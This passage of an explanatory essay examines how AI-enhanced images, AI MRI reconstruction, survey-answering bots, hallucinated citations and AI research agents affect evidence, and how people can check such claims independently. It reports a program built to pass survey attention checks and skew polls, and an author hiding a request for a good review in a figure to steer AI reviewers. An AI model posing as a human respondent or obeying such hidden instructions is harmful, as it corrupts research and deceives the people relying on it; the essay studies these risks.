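Phones have several ways of making a picture from too little light, and some involve more guesswork than others. One way is to merge several exposures, each of which samples the scene slightly differently because the photographer's hand shakes. In the two-pixel example, a second reading that counted the left pixel twice would come to 15 for the even grey and 19 for the bright spot, which would distinguish the two without using past images. Learned sharpening relies more on past images, since it draws the edges and textures that usually produce that kind of blur. Generative zoom goes further and creates detail where the sensor recorded almost none.

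In 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos found a simple way to test whether Samsung phones add detail to photographs of the moon. Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* describes how the user shrank a picture of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it, displayed it on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) reported that the phone's picture showed detail that was missing from the screen. Samsung (2023) explained that its software recognises the moon and then enhances detail using deep learning and several merged frames, but denied overlaying an image. IBTimes UK's *Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra accused of capturing fake moon photos* reported that Tom's Guide got a fuzzy moon when it tried the test, possibly because its phone ran a different version of the software.

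The test could catch invented detail because the tester knew exactly what was in front of the phone. Someone photographing a strange event from far away doesn't have that knowledge. The moon is also an unusually easy subject. It always shows nearly the same side to the Earth, so a model trained on old pictures may well put the craters in the right places. But the picture might not show a crater that had formed the night before.

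Google built generative zoom into the Pixel 10 Pro in 2025. The phone's ordinary zoom uses several cameras, merged frames and machine learning to reach 30 times magnification. Beyond that, up to 100 times, a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, rebuilds the distant image with what Google calls "new, detail-rich pixels". The model runs on the phone.

Early results varied. In *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos with the Pixel 10*, a Tom's Guide reviewer photographed the moon with the phone and with a smart telescope, and found many of the phone's craters convincing but not entirely accurate. Android Authority described a photo of a passenger jet with very thin wings and an engine detached from one of them. The errors in the jet are obvious to anyone who has seen an aeroplane, but the reviewer needed a telescope to find those in the craters.

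Cameras have always introduced errors, but before generative AI those errors usually looked like errors. A viewer who sees a smear or a blocky patch can tell that the camera recorded little there, but not if generative AI has filled the area with a neatly drawn window.

Google has limited the risk in two ways, according to *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*. The phone saves the original alongside the processed picture, and the zoom model doesn't redraw any people it detects. The owner can compare the two files to see what the model added, but the original is too blurred to show whether the additions are right. A friend who receives only the processed picture can't make the comparison.

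### Medical scans

An MRI scanner collects its data line by line at a fixed rate, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer lines and have software make up for the missing ones. UCLA Health says that patients waited about a quarter as long as usual for an appointment at its clinics that adopted AI reconstruction. A doctor who refused all such software might get a more independent picture of the patient's brain, but might get it months later.

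In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019 preprint, published 2020) tested six neural networks that reconstruct medical scans. To see whether small, unexpected features would survive, they added playing-card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT" to the images. One network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all of them. Another, called Deep MRI, preserved them well, although its training data included nothing similar. But when the team made a change to the image that was too small to notice, Deep MRI produced false features that a doctor would find hard to dismiss. Established methods that don't use deep learning handled the same change without trouble. The team had used an algorithm to search for the most damaging changes, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors occur.

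The fastMRI challenge of 2020 compared reconstruction programs on real brain scans. Its organisers removed data from complete scans to imitate scanning four or eight times faster, so they could compare every reconstruction with the original. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) explains that a similarity score selected the finalists and six radiologists then judged how well those showed disease. According to the review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), the organisers found invented features in many of the best entries that the scores had missed. Some abnormal structures had come out looking normal. A score averaged over a whole image can stay high even when a small region that contains a tumour is wrong.

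Iagaru and colleagues quote a more recent clinical evaluation by Hakim and others of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial program. The accelerated scans had good or fair image quality in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences (series of images within an examination) contained new artefacts, which are features produced by the scanning or processing rather than by the patient. An artefact need not look like anatomy or disease, so this figure is not a rate of misdiagnosis. In two patients, however, new marks in the temporal lobes could have passed for signs of disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, confirmed there were no lesions.

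Missing details are harder to notice, since there is nothing odd to look at. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday and Peck, 2026) reproduces an example in which reconstruction erased the evidence of a torn meniscus in the knee. To study why this can happen, Iagaru and colleagues copied a cyst from one brain scan into another and adjusted it so that the accelerated measurement barely changed. The software's picture omitted the cyst. Because they had designed the cyst to be nearly invisible in the data, we can't infer from the experiment how many real cysts would disappear. When they tried the same with a mass, it left a clear trace in the measurement, so software that stayed consistent with the data could not have invented it.

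*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction (2025)* says it may be impossible to avoid invented features entirely, and suggests giving doctors a map of uncertainty with each scan. The map could show a doctor where to scan again, but if the model is faulty, the map may be wrong in the same places as the image.

### An enhanced frame from Minneapolis

In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Somebody used AI to enhance a grainy frame from a bystander's video of the scene, and the resulting image spread widely online. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing of US citizens by immigration officers. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) noted that one agent in the image had no head or hands and that a leg had blended into a gun on the ground. Durbin's spokesperson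 told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Channels TV, that staff realised only afterwards that the image had been edited.

The killing did happen, and Durbin could have shown the unedited frame, so the false details probably made no difference to his own judgment, but they could affect someone else's. Whether a shooting was justified may depend on where a gun was or what someone's hands were doing, and a grainy frame may leave those details unclear. An enhanced image can then make viewers confident about the point in dispute.

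The cable channel MS NOW aired a different altered picture, a portrait of Pretti that it had taken from the internet without realising that someone had edited it. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) reports that the edit made his shoulders look broader and that critics complained it made him more handsome. Broader shoulders have no bearing on whether the agents were right to shoot, but they might affect how much sympathy viewers feel, and learning what actually happened would not by itself correct that influence.

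A missing head is easy to spot, but better software will make fewer such mistakes. Comparing an image with the original footage will still work when nothing in the image looks strange. Witnesses can also help. When PolitiFact rejected another image shared as a real photograph of Pretti, it cited a New York Times report that witnesses had corroborated details in the videos.

### When there is no original to go back to

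Anyone who doubted the enhanced frame could look for the video, but some devices keep no record of their original input. Suppose a hearing aid uses a learned model to separate speech from background noise and plays only the result. If the model removes a word, the wearer can't replay what reached the microphone. She can ask the speaker to repeat it, but the repetition goes through the same model. To check without relying on the model, she can take the hearing aid out or ask the speaker to write the word down.

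An error in live translation can mislead two people at once. If an app drops the "not" when a doctor tells a patient not to take a medicine with alcohol, both of them hear fluent sentences and neither has a reason to stop. Having the app translate its own sentence back may help, but the same model could make a matching mistake in the other direction. A bilingual nurse could catch the error immediately, and the patient could catch it by checking a printed leaflet in their own language, provided that nobody used the same app to translate it.

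Someone whose smart glasses show labels on a clear lens can look past them at the thing itself, but a blind person who uses the glasses' camera for spoken descriptions can't, much like the blind voter who needs software to read a paper ballot. Manufacturers could have these devices keep the last few minutes of unprocessed sound or video for the user or a helper to review. That would also mean recording everyone nearby, and many people would object.

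### What a signed record proves

Keeping an original helps only if people can tell which file it is. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has developed a standard for this called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches statements to a file, such as where and when someone made it, what edits followed and whether AI made any of them. It also computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. This check uses ordinary cryptography, so it doesn't depend on an AI system to assess whether the picture looks real.

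A valid record is good evidence that a particular device, program or organisation signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA says explicitly that the record can't show whether the picture is true. If the phone in the moon test had signed its photographs, the moon with the added detail would have carried a valid signature, because the software added the detail before the point of signing. The record could also have stated that AI was involved, but nobody could have learned from it which craters to doubt, or that the "moon" was a computer screen.

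The recorded history can have gaps too. If someone crops a photograph in a program that doesn't support the standard, the record may not mention the crop. People can also remove the record from the file. C2PA addresses removal with an invisible watermark or a digital fingerprint of the picture, either of which can lead software to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. Because signing is optional, the lack of a record doesn't show that a picture is fake. Signed footage from Minneapolis would have helped people identify the real frame, but a bystander with an older phone could film the same events just as honestly and have no signature.

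### Human eyes and memory also fill gaps

Human vision also has to infer a scene from incomplete data. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but people rarely notice it because the brain fills it in from the surroundings. Memory can be just as unreliable. In an experiment that Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer published in 1974, students watched films of car accidents. Students asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other gave higher speeds than those asked about cars that "hit" each other. A week later, the first group was also more likely to remember broken glass, though the film had shown none. A witness, like a learned model, can add a detail because similar scenes usually include it.

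So unaided observation can't claim to be more accurate than a good camera, and often it is less so. Its advantage is that its mistakes have different causes. Suppose that the question is whether a man was holding anything, that a processed picture gets such questions wrong 5% of the time, and that a bystander gets them wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, 100 such cases will on average turn out like this:

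| | Bystander right | Bystander wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picture right | 76 | 19 |
| Picture wrong | 4 | 1 |

The bystander is four times as likely as the picture to be wrong, yet her account contradicts four of the five wrong pictures. A second person who knew only what the picture showed would contradict none of them, however carefully he looked. But the bystander also contradicts 19 correct pictures. When the two disagree, the picture is therefore still more likely to be right, by 19 to 4, and it makes sense to look for a third source.

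These figures depend on the mistakes being unrelated. A bystander who sees an enhanced image on the news before anyone interviews her may remember what it showed, and her agreement with it would be weak evidence that the image is accurate. Investigators can reduce that risk by writing down her account before she sees any pictures. Bystanders who have talked to each other may also share mistakes, as may people who share a prejudice about who is likely to be armed.

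Many facts also can't be observed directly. A patient can feel a headache but can't see her own brain, and nobody can see the average temperature of a district, so checking an AI system's claims about either requires another instrument.

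## Independent measurement by instruments, statistics and surveys

Calculating the average temperature of a district requires thermometers in several places. A person may own one of them but has to trust strangers for the other readings. People also rely on strangers' measurements for an inflation rate, or for the share of a town that opposes clearing a forest. They need a reason to believe such figures before using them to check an AI system, usually a record of how the instruments were calibrated, a published method, and a second measurement by someone whose interests differ from the first measurer's.

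### Why a stranger can trust a reading

Calibrating a thermometer means comparing it with a more accurate one and recording the difference. The foreman's firm might send its thermometer to a laboratory, which compares it with a reference thermometer that a national measurement institute has calibrated. The institute checks its own instruments against fixed points in nature, such as 0.01 degrees Celsius, the only temperature at which ice, liquid water and water vapour can exist together in equilibrium. Specialists call a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with a stated uncertainty at each link.

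The uncertainties matter because errors accumulate along the chain. Suppose the institute's uncertainty is 0.01 degrees, the laboratory's is 0.05 and the site thermometer's is 0.2. If the errors are unrelated, the combined uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{0.01^2+0.05^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.21$$

Almost all of the uncertainty in the foreman's reading comes from the site thermometer, so a better laboratory would hardly reduce it. People usually report about twice the standard uncertainty, which here is about 0.2 degrees, to give a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. His reading of 38 degrees therefore means roughly 37.6 to 38.4. A reading of 38.5 from a similar thermometer would be consistent with his, but a reading of 41 would not. Without stated uncertainties, he couldn't tell whether a difference between two thermometers was ordinary or a sign that one was faulty.

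Calibrating a thermometer doesn't correct for where it is placed, so weather services publish rules on how to shelter it and how high to mount it. Publishing the method also lets anyone who doubts a reading repeat the measurement.

The firm loses money whenever work stops, so it may tend to record temperatures that are too low. A union that wants more breaks might err the other way. If each keeps its own thermometer and both record 38 degrees, wishful reading is unlikely to explain the result. Two thermometers belonging to the firm would give less assurance, however accurate they were.

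### The Paris airport readings

Météo-France, the French weather service, has a station at Charles de Gaulle airport outside Paris. On the evening of 6 April 2026, its temperature reading suddenly rose by about 4 degrees. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that on 15 April the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes, after the day had already begun to cool.

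Each spike set the day's highest temperature, which the betting site Polymarket used to settle contracts on Paris weather. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader staked $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. The profit was about 180 times the stake, so the price implied that the bet had less than a 1% chance of winning.

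Yet 22 degrees is a plausible April temperature at the airport. *Fiche climatologique* (2026), Météo-France's record sheet for the station, lists an average April maximum of 15.8 degrees and an April record high of 28.6. A program that rejected only impossible values would have accepted the spikes.

The neighbouring stations showed that something was wrong. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump, NPR reports. A mass of warm air would normally warm several stations, while a heat source beside one sensor warms only that sensor. A simple way to use this is to track the difference between the airport and the average of its neighbours:

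$$d=T_{\text{airport}}-\overline{T}_{\text{neighbours}}$$

On a warm evening both terms rise and *d* hardly changes. If only the airport's reading rises by 5 degrees, *d* also rises by 5. Anyone with access to the stations' records can make this comparison without AI and without a theory of what happened at the airport.

However, the comparison probably wouldn't distinguish a half-degree spike from the ordinary differences between stations, and half a degree could still decide a bet. It also wouldn't reveal an error that all the stations shared, such as one from a faulty reference thermometer. Traceable calibration should catch this, but it wouldn't have helped here. If somebody heated the air around the sensor, a perfectly calibrated thermometer would have measured the heated air correctly.

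The people who reported both temperature spikes to Météo-France had their own reasons to watch the station. They included members of Infoclimat, a French nonprofit for weather and climate enthusiasts, and Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather meets stated conditions. In The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, Hallali said he had seen "an isolated jump, at one single station".

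People could see the reading was odd long before anyone had a good explanation. They first suspected sensor drift or a maintenance problem, Infoclimat's administrator said, according to Digi24's *Pariuri suspecte câștigate pe starea vremii* ("Suspicious bets won on the weather"). After the second spike, commenters on the association's forum turned their attention to the bets.

The spikes and the payouts are well documented, but tampering remains an allegation. Météo-France inspected the station and then complained to the airport police. It referred to "physical findings on one of our instruments", as quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026). The police confirmed that they had received the complaint and that their cybercrime division was investigating (Down, 2026, *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets*).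 But Météo-France did not officially connect the readings with Polymarket (Lilley, 2026, *Were French weather forecasts manipulated in betting scam?*). The hairdryer mentioned in many headlines was a guess from online forums.

The winnings don't identify a culprit either, because someone can win a bet without knowing that anybody has touched the sensor. Down reports that three accounts made more than $280,000 from bets on the temperature on 15 April, far more than the usual figure of $34,000 for both days. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) ("The most improbable scam of 2026") said in late April that there had been no arrest, and no official finding on the cause seems to have followed. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, but that order doesn't establish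 what happened to the sensor.

Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April and let the earlier payouts stand. The new contracts still depended on a single station. According to Clubic, the old station stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre-high barrier and with no camera. A better fence would help, and so would using more stations. If the airport station read 22 degrees and two nearby stations read 17 and 18, the median would be 18, and a cheat would have to heat a second sensor to change it much.

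Gamblers have interfered with weather records before, at several stages from measurement to publication. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska quotes an 1871 report of speculators blocking the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers in American cities offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures. In St. Louis, they also altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to newspapers, and the Weather Bureau asked papers to refuse any report with erasures.

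A second rain gauge could expose a blocked pipe, and the weather office's log could expose a number changed on its way to the newspaper. A bribed official is harder to catch because he can write the same false number in both the log and the report, so someone outside the office has to repeat the measurement.

### Argentina's inflation figures

In early 2007, the Argentine government replaced the official in charge of consumer price statistics at INDEC, the national statistics institute. For the next several years, the official annual inflation rate stayed at around 10% or less, while private economists usually estimated inflation at above 20%.

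Nobody could settle this by inspecting one instrument. A price index is a weighted average of many price changes, which in its simplest form is

$$I=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{p_{i,t}}{p_{i,0}}$$

where each *p* is the price of a good at the start or at time *t*, and *w* is the good's share of household spending. Suppose bread has gone up by 30% and fuel by 10%. If households spend equally on the two, inflation is 20%. An office that gave bread a weight of only 20% would report 14% without falsifying a single price. An outsider therefore needs to see the weights and the method as well as the prices.

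The economist Alberto Cavallo built his own price indexes, using software to collect prices every day from supermarket websites. *Online and official price indexes* (2013) compares these indexes with official ones in five Latin American countries. The online index came fairly close to the official one in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina it rose much faster than the official one.

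The other four countries served as a test of the method. If online supermarket prices exaggerated inflation in general, they should have done so in Brazil too. The online index left out things supermarkets don't sell, such as haircuts and rent, so it could not give Argentina's exact inflation rate, but that omission is unlikely to explain such a large gap in only one country. Shoppers could also compare the prices Cavallo's software recorded with those on the shelf, so nobody had to trust the software completely.

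A false inflation rate can distort moral judgments. Suppose a government raises pensions by 10% a year, in line with its official inflation figure, while prices rise by 20%. After five years, pensions have risen by 61% and prices by 149%, so a pension buys about a third less than before. A voter who trusts the official figure may think the government has kept its promise to pensioners. Argentina's official poverty figures had a related problem, because the cost of basic goods determined who counted as poor.

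Many Argentines adjusted the official inflation figure for the bias they suspected in it, rather than believing or ignoring it. Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found this in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016), using household inflation expectations and a survey experiment that gave people inflation figures from official or unofficial sources. Someone who thinks the official rate is always 10 points too low, for example, will read 10% as 20%. If the official rate then rises to 12%, she will infer that real inflation has reached 22%.

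A biased statistic can still be informative if people know roughly how large the bias is and it stays about the same. If someone corrects the official inflation figure for a 10-point bias, and the bias grows to 15 points without her noticing, her correction will be 5 points short. She can find out only by comparing the official figure with something else, such as her grocery bills or a private index.

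The Argentine government made that comparison harder by fining economists who published their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress responded by publishing an average of private estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013 and lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government had begun rebuilding the statistics. Anyone who wants to correct for an AI system's bias needs the same kind of outside comparison, because knowing that a chatbot favours its maker's interests doesn't help much without some idea of how much it does so on the question at hand.

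### Surveys and AI respondents

A survey can record what people say they care about, which a thermometer can't measure. If a chatbot told the council that nearly everyone in town wanted to save the forest, a good survey could show that most residents would accept losing it. That would correct a factual belief about residents' values, but it wouldn't show that the residents were right.

Many surveys now recruit volunteers online and pay them a small amount for each questionnaire. To catch people who click without reading, researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, published in PNAS in 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood tested how well these checks work against AI. He built a program that answered surveys as an invented person, keeping its answers consistent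 with earlier ones and matching its writing to the person's level of education. It passed nearly all the standard attention checks.

Westwood also showed that someone could instruct the program to push a poll towards a chosen answer. If a poll of 1,500 people split 765 to 735, adding 31 false respondents to the losing side would reverse the result. The original lead was already within the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points for a sample of this size. But a margin of error measures only the chance variation from sampling real people, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A poll of 100,000 respondents would have a tiny margin of error even if a tenth of them were programs.

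False answers can also distort academic research even when nobody intends them to. Westwood found that his program could infer what a researcher hoped to show and give answers that supported it. Someone who runs such programs only to collect survey payments could therefore produce false evidence for a theory about moral judgment.

His experiment shows what a program can do, but it doesn't measure how many respondents in real surveys are programs. Survey companies can make cheating harder by verifying identities, limiting each person to one account and looking for unusual typing or mouse movements. These measures should help, but an identity check can't stop a real person from pasting the questions into a chatbot. Makers of survey-answering programs can also test them against software that looks for AI-like behaviour, so that software has to keep up.

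Address-based sampling avoids part of the problem. Researchers draw addresses at random from a postal list and write to the people who live there, so nobody can volunteer. Suppose a fraudster controls 100 addresses in a country with 130 million, and the researchers write to 10,000. The expected number of letters that reach the fraudster is

$$100\times\frac{10{,}000}{130{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.008$$

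The fraudster could expect a letter from fewer than one in a hundred such surveys, but could try to join every survey in an open online panel.

Random recruitment was useful even before AI respondents became a concern. In late 2023, a poll of online volunteers suggested that a sizeable minority of young Americans believed the Holocaust was a myth. The Pew Research Center asked a panel it had recruited at random, largely by post, and found that very few did. A reader who saw only the first poll might have drawn a grim conclusion about a generation's values from careless or dishonest answers.

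Address-based surveys cost more, many people never reply, and those who do may differ from those who don't. People who answer online can still use a chatbot. An interviewer at the door makes that much harder, although some people are less honest face to face about views that might embarrass them. The council could send interviewers to a random sample of homes and let residents fill in sensitive answers on paper. That would be practical for one important decision in one town, but not for every question a researcher wants to ask.

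### When AI is already part of the measurement

A figure can come from real people or real instruments and still depend on AI. Many surveys ask people to answer in their own words, and somebody then has to sort the answers into categories. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses machine learning to classify most of the written descriptions in its survey of workplace injuries. Human coders also make mistakes and disagree with each other, so replacing them may well improve the statistics. But if a program recorded every roofer's collapse from heat as a fall, the published table would show too few heat illnesses, and readers couldn't tell from the table that anything was wrong.

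To find such errors, people can code a random sample of the original descriptions without seeing how the program coded them. If the program gets 10% of descriptions wrong, a random sample of 50 has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of containing no mistakes. But a random sample can easily miss rare categories. If one description in 200 concerns heat, a sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing none. A checker who cares about heat illness should therefore also search the original text for words such as "hot" and "dehydrated", and read the matches. Both checks require the agency to keep the original descriptions.

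Statisticians also use models to estimate missing values, a practice called imputation. When a weather station fails for a day, a learned model can estimate its readings from those of surrounding stations. Statisticians can test the model by hiding some real readings from it and comparing its estimates with them. If stations tend to fail in extreme heat, this test can make the model look more accurate than it is, because most of the hidden readings will come from milder days.

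Imputed readings are also a poor check on other stations' readings. If a model has filled the gap in the airport's record using data from its neighbours, the airport's reading will agree with theirs, and *d* will be close to zero whatever the real temperature was. If a weather service labels each estimated value, people can leave it out of such comparisons. Without the label, they may count one station's reading as two independent measurements.

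Some researchers ask a language model to answer as members of the public would. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey participants and found that its answers often reproduced patterns in human opinion. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers were close to those of real Americans on average, but varied less than real people's answers and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date it was given.

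A simulation with too little variation can make a divided town look unanimous. Suppose half the residents count the loss of the insect as −40 and half as −5, all of them count the jobs as +10, and the risk of extinction is 30%. The first half get a sum of −2 and oppose the development, while the others get 8.5 and support it. Now suppose a model simulates a thousand residents who all count the loss as −22.5, the correct average. Each gets a sum of 3.25, so they all support the development. Running the simulation again would probably produce the same answer, and the council would discover the mistake only by asking real residents.

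## Checking scientific claims without AI tools

Lobsters can't tell us whether boiling hurts them. Austria, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and some Australian territories have banned boiling lobsters alive, according to *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, and the UK recognises decapods (the group that includes lobsters, crabs and prawns) as sentient. Most people who eat lobster would probably agree that it is wrong to cause an animal severe pain for no good reason, so for them, whether boiling lobsters alive is wrong depends largely on whether lobsters feel pain.

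Biologists distinguish pain, an unpleasant experience, from nociception, in which nerves detect something harmful and may set off a reflex. *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean* explains that finding such nerves in a crab doesn't establish that it feels pain. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that reflexes can't easily explain. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, shore crabs balanced avoiding a shock against avoiding bright light, and used a shelter less if they had been shocked there.

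AI can now take part in every stage of research on a question like this. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett (2024) write that scientists hope to use it to search the literature, stand in for research subjects, analyse data and judge papers. They worry that scientists who use such tools will think they understand more than they do. They base their argument on earlier work in psychology and philosophy and did not measure this effect in scientists who use AI.

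### Searching the literature

Someone who asks a chatbot for studies of crab pain may get references to papers that don't exist. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large counts of such references. In a letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported finding 4,046 among 125.6 million references in biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one nonexistent reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026. Another team examined four collections of papers and estimated that there were about 147,000 nonexistent references in 2025 alone.

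The *Lancet* count is probably too low, as Topaz has said. It also depended partly on AI, which his team used to tell invented references from badly formatted ones. In a smaller study of computing education papers, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented.

Even a few invented references can matter. According to R&D World, the papers that Topaz's team flagged for them included 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, and never because of the invented references.

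Checking whether a paper exists takes a minute or two with a library catalogue, but checking whether it supports the claim that cites it takes longer. A chatbot might cite *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* as proof that crabs feel pain. The crabs did react at the leg that researchers had injected with acid, but the paper calls pain "impossible to prove in non-verbal species", and morphine made no difference to the reaction. To find papers that the chatbot left out, a reader can look up the sources cited in an article by someone who doubts that crabs feel pain.

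### Experiments and analysis

Some researchers already use language models in place of survey respondents, and they could similarly train a model on videos of crabs and experiment on simulated ones. But the simulation would tend to repeat the behavior in those videos, so it would be a poor way to discover something new about real crabs. Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their AI tools. Researchers can check the simulated results by testing real crabs in a tank. If software scores the videos of those tests, a person who doesn't know which crabs received acid can rescore some of them.

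A reader can check some analyses by hand if the researchers publish their data. Suppose they inject eight crabs with acid and eight with water, and five of the acid group shed the injected leg while none of the others do. If the same five crabs would have shed a leg whichever injection they got, the chance that all five would end up in the acid group is

$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{16}{5}}=\frac{56}{4368}\approx 1.3\%$$

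Readers can spot other errors without any calculation. In Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the psychologist Sandra Grinschgl describes noticing that the bars in a published chart didn't match their labels. The paper was about how AI affects people's confidence in their work, and the journal retracted it after the author refused to share his data. Retraction Watch also reports that *Science* has issued an expression of concern about Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment on conspiracy beliefs. The researchers had found inconsistencies in their own dataset but say the findings still hold after a reanalysis.

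AI agents can also carry out a whole study if its experiments run on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

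They rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the team found no evidence of faked or hidden results. But the agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped those ideas too soon, and left more than half of their credit unspent. One agent tried a few signals that might show when a model was facing unfamiliar data, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake in crab research would be to study three behaviours, find that reflexes could explain them all, and conclude that crabs feel no pain.

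Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Their method is hard to repeat because it depends on people who have worked on the question themselves.

### Writing and peer review

Researchers also use AI to help write papers. R&D World describes an analysis that found signs of this in up to 22% of computer science papers. In crab research, a model polishing a cautious sentence might change "consistent with pain" to "shows pain". A co-author can catch this by comparing the new sentence with the results.

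Reviewers use AI as well. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) cites an analysis by Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. The analysis classed about 21% of the reviews for ICLR, a major AI conference, as entirely AI-generated, although such detectors make mistakes. Some authors have tried to take advantage of AI reviewers. Retraction Watch reports that one hid a request for a "balanced but ultimately good review" in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. A person would see only the graph, so the hidden text can't influence a reviewer who works without AI.

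Human reviewers aren't very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. So it means little that one of three papers by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored well enough for acceptance at an ICLR workshop. AI reviewers may be stricter. The agents set up AI reviewers to judge their own drafts, and these reviewers rejected every draft and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

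### Replication

Replication tests whether an experiment gives the same result again, whereas peer reviewers judge a report of the experiment. Critics of crustacean pain research had complained that nobody had replicated an experiment in which prawns groomed antennae treated with irritants. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* reports similar results for the eyestalks of glass prawns. This wasn't an exact repeat, because the researchers treated a different part of the body, but it makes the first result less likely to be a fluke.

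A laboratory can check a result without AI by repeating the published method with its own prawns. If an AI system had invented the original results, there would be no reason to expect real prawns to match them. Two laboratories that score their videos with the same program could still share its errors, and a team repeating its own work may repeat its own habits, such as counting any touch of the antenna as grooming. A replication by an unconnected laboratory that scores behaviour by eye would be stronger evidence.

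However, repeating an experiment on behaviour can't establish what an animal experiences. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* concludes that each consistent result makes pain more likely, but that probably no one will ever know for certain. It also lists evidence against pain. For example, crustaceans don't seem to respond to cold or to capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot.

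### Testing predicted proteins

The lack of response to capsaicin may depend on the shape of a protein. In mammals, capsaicin acts on a receptor protein in the nerves that detect harm. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. A biologist could use it to guess whether capsaicin would fit a crab's nearest equivalent of that receptor.

Researchers can test the predicted shape by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein and using the scattered rays to map where its electrons are. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with such maps in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). Many predictions matched closely, but others didn't, even in places AlphaFold had rated as very reliable.

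AI can get into this test too. X-ray detectors record how strong the scattered rays are but lose other information needed for the map, so researchers often start from a guess at the shape, and that guess may now come from AlphaFold. To avoid simply confirming the guess, they set aside a small share of the measurements, fit the model to the rest, and calculate

$$R_{\text{free}}=\frac{\sum\big|\,|F_{\text{obs}}|-|F_{\text{calc}}|\,\big|}{\sum|F_{\text{obs}}|}$$

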